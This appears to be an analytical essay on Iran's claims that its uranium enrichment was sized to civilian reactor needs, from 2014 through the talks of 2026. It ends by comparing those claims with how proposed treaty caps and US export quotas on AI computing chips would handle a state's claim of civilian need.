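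| Date | Installed (SWU a year) | Enriching (SWU a year) | Installed capacity as a share of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the 2015 agreement | 3,500 to 5,060 | 3,500 to 5,060 | 2 to 3 percent |
| February 2025, Albright and colleagues | 58,763 | about 43,800 | 31 percent |
| May 2025, from Iran Watch | 71,000 to 96,000 | 54,000 to 72,500 | 37 to 50 percent |

The upper figures for May are probably too high, because they rely partly on outputs claimed by Iranian officials. At the average output per machine estimated by Albright and colleagues, the 21,951 centrifuges installed by then would provide about 64,000 SWU. So eleven years after Khamenei's speech, and four years after dropping the last of the limits, Iran had about a third of the capacity he had asked for. That was twelve to eighteen times what the 2015 agreement allowed and, by the Princeton group's estimate, enough to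 make more than half of Bushehr's fuel.

Iran used little of this capacity for reactor fuel. It was converting 650 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to under 5 percent into fuel for the Arak reactor, and making fuel assemblies for the Tehran Research Reactor. By 17 May 2025 it had also accumulated 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The National's *Iran steps up production of highly enriched uranium, UN watchdog says* (2025). No power reactor uses uranium enriched to that level. Producing this stockpile takes about 45,000 SWU, or half the work needed for a year's fuel for Bushehr, by the standard formula with 0.4 percent U-235 left in the waste.

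Albright and colleagues saw this as proof that Iran was not pursuing the fuel programme it described. A country that wanted power-reactor fuel would stockpile uranium enriched to 4 to 5 percent, they argued, whereas Iran had used much of its stock at that level to make 60 percent material. Their argument is strong, although Iran's stock of uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 percent did grow by 41 percent in the months they were reviewing, to 3.7 tonnes. They also calculated that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at Fordow in less than a week. The twelve months' warning had disappeared, mostly because uranium already at 60 percent needs so little further enrichment for a bomb that a few cascades are enough. In a report quoted by SpaceWar, the IAEA called the accumulation a "serious concern" and said that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing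 such material.

Iran replied on 31 May that the agency had written its report under political pressure. Its statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), cited the country's right to a peaceful programme that included enrichment, Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, and the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement. The first two do not establish a civilian use for 60 percent uranium. The withdrawal is a better explanation for the enrichment. Iran abandoned its commitments in stages, starting a year after the United States left, and during one of those steps in 2019 Salehi warned the Europeans to honour theirs. This suggests Iran was using the higher enrichment as leverage, but the material would have been just as useful for a weapon.

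The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). They also destroyed Iran's ability to make more centrifuges and the uranium hexafluoride to feed them. Inspectors had been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, so they did not know how many finished centrifuges Iran still had in storage.

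## The needs-based plan of February 2026 and the offer of free fuel

After the attacks of June 2025, Iran had no working enrichment plant, so when it negotiated with the United States the following February, it had to justify building a new one. Oman mediated three rounds of talks. At the last, in Geneva on 26 February 2026, Abbas Araghchi, by then Iran's foreign minister, showed the Americans a plan of about seven pages that based Iran's enrichment needs on the fuel its reactors would use over ten years. Iran had made the same kind of argument in 2014, but now it wanted a much smaller plant, to fuel research reactors instead of Bushehr.

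The change suited what Washington was reportedly willing to discuss. Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026) reports that a senior American official had said the administration would consider "token" enrichment if it left Iran no possible path to a bomb. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Iran might keep very limited enrichment for medical purposes only. The Tehran Research Reactor makes medical isotopes, so it was the obvious reactor for Iran to base its case on. FDD (2026) called even token enrichment a "grave mistake", arguing that enriching to 1 percent takes roughly half the effort of reaching weapons grade. By the standard formula it takes less than a fifth, although a country with any working plant can go on to enrich further.

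### What the plan contained

Iran let the American negotiators read the plan but not keep it, and nobody has published it. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest description, but Davenport had not seen the text and relied on officials who knew what was in it. Under the plan, Iran would pause enrichment for several years, giving up little at first because it had no enrichment plant to run. It would then use up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges to enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent, as fuel for the Tehran reactor and other research reactors it planned to build. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, and it would accept broad oversight by the IAEA. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium.

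The day before the meeting, Iran International's *Iran offered to cut enrichment but keep stockpile* (2026) reported a milder version of the offer, described by an Arab diplomat, with an enrichment ceiling of about 3.6 percent and a seven-year pause. The Americans wanted a pause of at least ten years. The diplomat may have left out the research reactor fuel, or Iran may have raised the ceiling before the talks.

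In one respect this went further than Zarif's 2014 offer, because Iran would stop enriching for some years instead of holding its capacity steady. But the Americans had only a quick reading in the meeting room, whereas in 2014 Iranian officials had given enough figures in public for others to check their arithmetic.

Davenport also found it unclear in what order Iran meant to carry out the steps. The order matters because Iran usually finishes its reactors late. The plant would probably have stayed small for years if each group of cascades had to wait for a finished reactor, but if Iran could install them on fixed dates, it might have had all 30 cascades with only the old Tehran reactor to fuel.

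### Five times what?

American officials said the plan would have let Iran enrich at five times what the 2015 agreement allowed, but news reports differ on whether this referred to enrichment capacity or the level of enrichment. New Kerala's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Plan* (2026), a story from the Indian agency IANS, reports the figure as capacity and attributes it to the IAEA. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports it as the level of enrichment.

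Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, was clearly referring to the enrichment level when he briefed reporters on 3 March. Davenport quotes him as saying that 20 percent was "more than five times" the earlier limit, which was 3.67 percent. In the IANS story, the word "capacity" is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's word rather than Witkoff's.

The claim about capacity is roughly right too. An IR-6 cascade has 174 machines, according to Iran Watch, so 30 cascades would contain 5,220. Salehi had claimed that each IR-6 could produce 10 SWU a year. *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) found that the machine was achieving about half of its theoretical output, which would be 5 SWU if Salehi's figure is the theoretical one. A more pessimistic assumption is that the IR-6 does no better than the IR-2m, which produces 3.67 SWU a year in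 a full cascade, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*. The table compares the results with the 2015 limit of 5,060 IR-1s, which comes to about 4,050 SWU a year using Iran Watch's estimate of 0.8 SWU per machine.

| Assumed output of one IR-6 (SWU a year) | Capacity of 30 cascades (SWU a year) | Multiple of the 2015 limit |
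|---|---|---|
| 3.67, the same as an IR-2m | 19,200 | 4.7 |
| 5, half of Salehi's figure | 26,100 | 6.4 |
| 10, Salehi's figure | 52,200 | 12.9 |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, so "roughly five times" was fair for capacity, though perhaps a little low. The enrichment level is also about five times, but that is a coincidence.

Capacity was the more serious problem. At 26,100 SWU a year, Iran could make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in about ten weeks, compared with a year under the 2015 agreement. An official in The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) says the plan would have kept Iran only weeks away from enough material for a bomb. At full capacity, that would have been true even if Iran had kept its promise to hold no enriched gas.

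Witkoff complained instead that the 20 percent ceiling would "peel off two months" from the process. Davenport could not tell how he had reached this figure. It is about right for 30 cascades if Iran already has about 140 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in gas form, because the remaining enrichment would then take less than a week instead of ten weeks. But Iran had offered not to accumulate such a stock, and Davenport faults Witkoff for leaving that out of his assessment.

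### More cascades than the reactors could use

The Tehran Research Reactor uses roughly 5 to 7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent a year, according to Davenport. Producing that much takes about 170 to 235 SWU by the standard formula, with 0.4 percent U-235 left in the waste. One IR-6 cascade, at 5 SWU per machine, would cover even the 830 SWU that the Iranian writers claimed in 2014.

The other 29 cascades were therefore for reactors that Iran had not built. By Glaser and colleagues' estimate, a plant of 26,100 SWU could fuel seventeen 10-megawatt research reactors. All the research reactors Iran had or was planning in 2014 would need only nine or ten of the 30 cascades. Witkoff spoke only of "a few other research reactors", and it is hard to see how a few could use so much capacity, although the 2026 list may have included larger reactors and any plant needs some to spare.

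Davenport concedes most of this. She calls the ten-year reactor plan "likely overly ambitious", notes that Iran has often announced reactors it never built, and accepts that the proposal was not restrictive enough to be a good barrier to a weapon. She also thinks it was an opening offer, and that Iran would probably have settled for less. As in 2014, Iran seems to have asked for considerably more than its reactors needed, and the other side could have responded by going through the list of reactors with the Iranians one by one.

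### The offer and the refusal

At the same meeting, Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and fellow negotiator, offered to supply Iran's fuel for free. An official quoted by IANS described the offer as "free nuclear fuel forever" for a civil programme, while Davenport understood it to cover the research reactors. Witkoff reasoned that if Iran really wanted to make medicines, it would take the fuel and give up enrichment. He said the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. Another official told reporters that the refusal was "a big tell".

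The Americans had a second reason for thinking that the stated need was a pretext. Witkoff said the Tehran reactor already had fuel for seven or eight years, and that Iran was stockpiling it to enrich further for weapons. (The Times of Israel reported something different from the same briefing, that Iran was asking to produce over seven times as much uranium as its medical work required. Davenport's quotation from Witkoff and an Australian report reposted in QOSHE's *A seven-page proposal was on the table* (2026) both refer to an existing supply of seven to eight years, so the newspaper probably turned a number of years into a multiple.)

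### Davenport's rebuttal

Davenport answers that the fuel was no secret. The IAEA had reported in May 2025 that Iran held 45.5 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in finished fuel assemblies. At 5 to 7 kilograms a year, that would last six and a half to nine years. Some of the fuel had come from Russia in instalments, and Iran's past trouble buying fuel was a plausible reason for keeping several years' supply.

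The assemblies were also a poor source of bomb material. They contained about 9 kilograms of U-235, little more than a third of one bomb's worth. (Davenport's April article describes all 45.5 kilograms as U-235, which would be almost enough for two bombs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), her earlier version, correctly calls it uranium enriched to 20 percent.) To enrich the uranium further, Iran would first have had to turn it back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the conversion plant in June 2025. Witkoff was also wrong to say that Iran enriched uranium at the reactor. His doubts about how much Iran used the reactor were better founded. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called its use "limited", though inspectors had recorded Iran loading new fuel in 2023.

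Davenport asks why Iran would have trusted the United States to deliver the free fuel. Trump had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it, and had joined Israel's attack in June 2025 while negotiations were under way. American law also required the two governments to negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, before the United States could export reactor fuel to Iran. Someone would also have to accept liability for putting the fuel into a reactor in Iran. Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised any of this with the Iranians. The offer they turned down was closer to a promise that he would try to get them fuel than to a supply contract.

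This is a convincing defence of the fuel stock, but it weakens Iran's case for enriching. A reactor with fuel until the early 2030s does not need a new enrichment plant soon. In June 2025 Iran also had 184.1 kilograms of 20 percent uranium as gas, enough to run the Tehran reactor for at least another 26 years. Diluting its 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium with natural uranium would yield about 1,350 kilograms at 20 percent, which would fuel the Tehran reactor and four 10-megawatt reactors for about seven years. Much of this material may be buried or damaged, and Iran would have to rebuild its conversion plant to use it. But if Iran could recover the uranium, it could fuel its research reactors for most of the ten-year plan without enriching any more, and it had already offered to dilute the 60 percent material.

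### What refusing free fuel shows

The refusal is good evidence that Iran wanted more than fuel, but it does not prove that Iran wanted a bomb. A government would also turn down the offer if it regarded enrichment as a national right or expected the supplier to break its promise. Iran had rejected every proposal for zero enrichment since the dispute began, so Witkoff could have predicted the answer whatever Iran's motive was.

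Distrust partly explains why Iran insists on enriching. Iran had reasons to doubt foreign suppliers well before Trump took office, and stronger reasons to doubt him. But it has run Bushehr on Russian fuel since 2011 and has imported Russian fuel for the Tehran reactor, so it is evidently willing to rely on a foreign supplier, and it still wants to enrich. If distrust of Washington were the only reason, Iran would have asked another supplier for the fuel.

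Iranian officials gave sovereignty as the reason. "We are not going to give it up," Araghchi told CBS News that week, adding that a sovereign country had every right to decide for itself. Iran has said this consistently for more than twenty years, even when this brought heavy sanctions. But Iran could have asserted a right to enrich with a single cascade, without 5,220 advanced centrifuges.

The best evidence for the American suspicion is the size of the plant and Iran's refusal since June 2025 to let inspectors into the bombed sites. But Iran offered to do without a stock of enriched gas. A government that mainly wanted to stay close to a bomb would be reluctant to give that up, because it shortens breakout time more than anything else the government could keep. American intelligence agencies saw no sign in March 2026 that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and Grossi saw no organised weapons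 programme. Iran may still have wanted the ability to make a bomb later without having decided to make one, in which case its leaders would have talked about sovereignty in the same way.

The Americans could have learned more about Iran's motives by making two other offers. The first was ten years' supply of finished fuel assemblies, made in Russia and delivered before Iran gave anything up. If Iran had accepted that in place of enrichment, its problem would have been distrust. The second was a single cascade, limited to under 5 percent, with no stock of gas and full inspection. Accepting that would have suggested that Iran cared about sovereignty, since such a plant would be of little use for either fuel or weapons. If Iran had refused both and held out for dozens of advanced cascades, the suspicion that it wanted a route to a bomb would have been much stronger. Axios' report suggests that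 Washington had considered something like the single cascade, but none of the accounts of the Geneva talks describes the Americans offering it.

### The war and the June memorandum

Oman's foreign minister reported "substantial progress" in Geneva, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. Kushner told Trump they could probably get an improved version of Obama's agreement, but it would take months. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Khamenei was among the dead. Davenport believes that Trump had probably chosen war before the third round ended and that only a complete Iranian surrender would have changed his mind. If so, the contents of the needs-based plan had little to do with its failure.

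A ceasefire stopped the fighting on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the signing to 18 June, whereas AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) gave the expected date as 19 June. According to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026), the wording comes from American officials who read it aloud to reporters, and Iran had not yet released its own text.

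In paragraph 8 of the memorandum, as transcribed in Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons. Its enriched uranium will at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides also agree to discuss "the issue of enrichment and other mutually agreed matters" related to Iran's "nuclear needs". The wording resembles the 2013 clause, in which the six powers agreed that Iran would have an enrichment programme limited by need, but it commits the United States only to discussing such a programme. Iran could still argue that the words "and other" make enrichment one of its recognised needs, while the United States could reply that it had promised only a discussion.

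The memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final agreement, which they could extend by mutual consent. It also froze Iran's nuclear programme. This suited Washington because American intelligence had found in March that Iran was not trying to rebuild its enrichment plants. By 24 July Trump was saying that the United States had to continue combat operations, according to APA's *Trump believes Iran not ready for deal* (2026). The deadline of 17 August passed without an agreement.

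### Where the talks stood in December 2026

It was still unclear in the autumn whether Washington would accept any enrichment. In October Vice President JD Vance called on Iran to do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity" and asked why a country that did not want a bomb needed 60 percent uranium. His question does not apply to ordinary reactor fuel. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) left open whether he was dropping the demand for zero enrichment or describing a first step. Iran's enrichment had been at a standstill since June 2025, and inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites, so it was also unclear how much capacity Iran had left to cut.

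Iran sent the United States a new nuclear proposal through Qatar, an Iranian official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026), published in early November. The official would not describe its contents, so nobody outside the talks knows whether Iran again based its request on a list of reactors. Iran would discuss the proposal only after the United States had met seven demands, including lifting sanctions, releasing frozen Iranian assets and paying war reparations, whereas the United States wanted nuclear issues in the talks from the start. Iran's security chief ruled out sending the country's enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

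On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," according to Reuters' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026). Indirect contacts continued, and he had suggested that military operations could resume in January, according to Benari's *Trump* (2026), a report for Israel National News. In remarks that Iran's state news agency carried on 6 December, Araghchi said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed". He also slightly softened the condition for talks, saying that the United States could either meet the seven demands or take steps to build confidence and then discuss the demands with Iran in technical talks.

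## Claims of need under proposed caps on AI computing power

Some researchers want governments to cap the computing power used to develop advanced AI, much as the six powers capped Iran's centrifuges. A state under such a cap could say, as Iran did, that it needed more computing power for civilian purposes. No government has adopted such a plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the plans as conceptual or in early negotiation and notes that they rely on technical controls that are not yet ready. But a few are detailed enough to show how a claim of need would be handled.

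AI developers use specialised chips to train a model, which takes an enormous number of calculations, and then to run the finished model for users. Most of the proposals limit training, because that is when a more capable system is created. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

### What the fullest draft treaty allows

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.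 Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover any new run of that size. A government that wanted a chatbot in its own language could still adapt an existing model, using up to 10^23 FLOP.

A state would have to show different things depending on what it wanted. The table gives computing power in H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

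| What the state wants | What the draft provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More chips to run existing AI models | Presumed approval if the seller is also in a member state; any cluster above 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility | A technical body |
| A training run above 10^24 FLOP for medicine, self-driving cars or another safe use | A possible exemption, with monitoring | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
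| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the decision depends on the risk of diversion or withdrawal | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Higher world production of AI chips | A possible yearly limit, with room for "modest expansion for approved applications" | The United States and China, by consensus |

The draft sets no national ceiling on chips, and owners could keep using theirs as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A health ministry that wanted more chips to run diagnostic software would therefore not have to prove that it needed them. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan in which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided that the longer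 breakout time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. The six powers had made the opposite choice with Iran and limited the number of centrifuges.

The clause on chip production comes closest to the "practical needs" test. It would allow for replacing old chips and for some growth in approved uses, while preventing stockpiles that would let a state build a dangerous system quickly after leaving the agreement. The clause thus combines a test of need with a test of breakout time. Like the interim agreement of 2013, the proposal has no rule for which test should prevail if they conflict.

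The draft is clearer about who decides. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Iran had a veto in 2014 because its programme was to be "mutually defined", whereas under this draft a country such as Brazil would have no veto unless the council admitted it.

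The training limits could also change, and the council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions mainly on evidence of safety, such as a long record of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Their conditions do not include rising civilian demand. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same plan, and its list of main elements includes no national allowance for civilian use.

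### Quotas and conditions for growth

A different proposal would use projected demand directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests production quotas for AI chips, modelled partly on the yearly quotas the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. The agency bases the drug quotas on projected legitimate use. Governments could later adjust the chip quotas in response to demand, risk, stockpiles or geopolitical stability.

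The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the agency sets quotas for companies it regulates and has no factories of its own. Under the chip proposal, countries or blocs would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinating through an international agreement or an alliance of producers. A government that wanted its chip industry to grow would have a reason to overestimate future need, and the proposal names nobody to check its forecast.

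Al Ramiah and colleagues would also limit how many chips each buyer could import. National export agencies would consider the buyer's identity, the type of chip and the number requested, as well as the intended use. Another of their mechanisms would give each chip a fixed budget of calculations and require the owner to apply for a new licence once it was used up. A state could then own enough chips for its hospitals but still have to justify using them each time the budget ran out.

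Other proposals would allow states computing power on conditions that have little to do with demand. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which states that complied with safeguards could build up large amounts of computing power. Iran wanted similar treatment once the limits on its enrichment expired.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when members should raise a limit on training, and recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for developing AI safely. Finke treats the economic benefits mainly as a reason to judge the risk accurately. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards any condition for raising the limit, whatever its purpose. A condition based on need would be especially easy to meet. Iran could have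 created a need for enrichment by letting its Russian fuel contract lapse, and an AI company could create demand for computing power by giving its services away.

Reviews might even lower the caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reports that treaty proposals call for periodic revision because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. One proposal would have members meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Iran could expect its cap to loosen on fixed dates, whereas a state under one of these treaties might see its cap shrink while its civilian demand grew.

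### The American quotas of 2025

The closest real case to a cap on AI computing power is the AI Diffusion rule, an export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as controlling who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could use them. The United States can ration AI chips without a treaty because American companies design most of the world's supply.

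The rule divided the world into three groups, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the members of each. The first contained the United States and 18 close partners. The third contained Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country was in the second group and had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 chip counts for 15,824 units, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s.

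Every country in the middle group, including India and Iceland, had the same quota, so the quota could not reflect a forecast of what each would use. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the aims were to keep critical technology from moving offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS declined to fix quotas for later years because national security requirements, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Changes in the industry might have led BIS to consider demand, but only according to its own assessment.

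A country could get more chips if the companies building data centres there won special approval. To qualify, a company had to meet requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. It then received its own allowance, and its chips no longer counted against the country's quota. Extra capacity depended on security, so a government would not have gained any by proving that it was short of computing power.

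Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the impact of the AI diffusion rule. One reason may be that 17 of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group of countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, whose main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026. No country was ever held to its quota, so it is unknown how Washington would have responded to a country that used its quota up.

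Later American rules have not been based on need either. A January 2026 rule caps sales of certain chips to China according to sales in the United States, regardless of Chinese demand. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that this would allow China up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, half the American total, assuming that American customers had bought 85 percent of the two million sold.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. An importer's plans may influence a licensing decision, but having a civilian use for chips does not entitle a country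 to them under the rule.

### How a claim for chips would compare with Iran's

Some work on AI treaties draws on Iran's case. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the 2015 agreement as a case study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines its inspections, and Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions and air strikes on Iran as precedents for enforcement. None of them appears to discuss the dispute over "practical needs", so the comparison below does not come from them.

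In both cases the state making the claim has much control over the forecast. Iran decided which reactors to announce and whether to keep buying Russian fuel. A government that wanted more chips could announce a national AI tutor or medical service and count all its future users toward its need. But outsiders could check Iran's figure for Bushehr with the standard formula for separative work. No such formula exists for a country's AI use, which depends on how many people use a service, how often they use it, and how efficient the models become. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a forecast that ignored the trend would be 27 times too high after three years.

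Chips, like centrifuges, can be used for both civilian and dangerous purposes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the limit they propose, 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, built to run permitted services, would pass that limit in under three hours. A plant of 190,000 SWU would take three days to make enough material for a bomb. Passing the limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous system, since companies had already trained dozens of models above it by 2025. The six powers could calculate a safe number of centrifuges from the separative work needed for a bomb, but negotiators could not do the same for chips because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI system would take.

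When a state says it needs chips, others can also tell it to rent them. Cloud companies sell computing time over the internet, just as Russia sells Iran fuel for Bushehr, and the draft treaty would let owners use chips remotely in monitored facilities. But renting leaves a customer more exposed to a cut-off than buying fuel does, because computing time cannot be stored. Iran could stockpile fuel, as it did for the Tehran Research Reactor, whereas a service that depends on rented computing time stops as soon as the supplier cuts it off.

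The danger is real. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence for chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. A state that expected to face such a rule would have a better argument for owning chips than Iran had for making its own fuel for Bushehr. But owning chips would not make it independent for long, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years and few countries can make replacements.

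Iran also argued that it had to start building enrichment capacity years before it would need the fuel. A state can prepare for AI demand much faster. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the quickest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the quickest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. If other members would sell it chips, a government could wait until people were using a service before asking for more computing capacity.

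A state that wanted to make its own chips would be in a position much closer to Iran's. A chip industry takes a long time to build and could then supply chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the agreement, acquire a chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires both American and Chinese consent for each transfer of chipmaking equipment.
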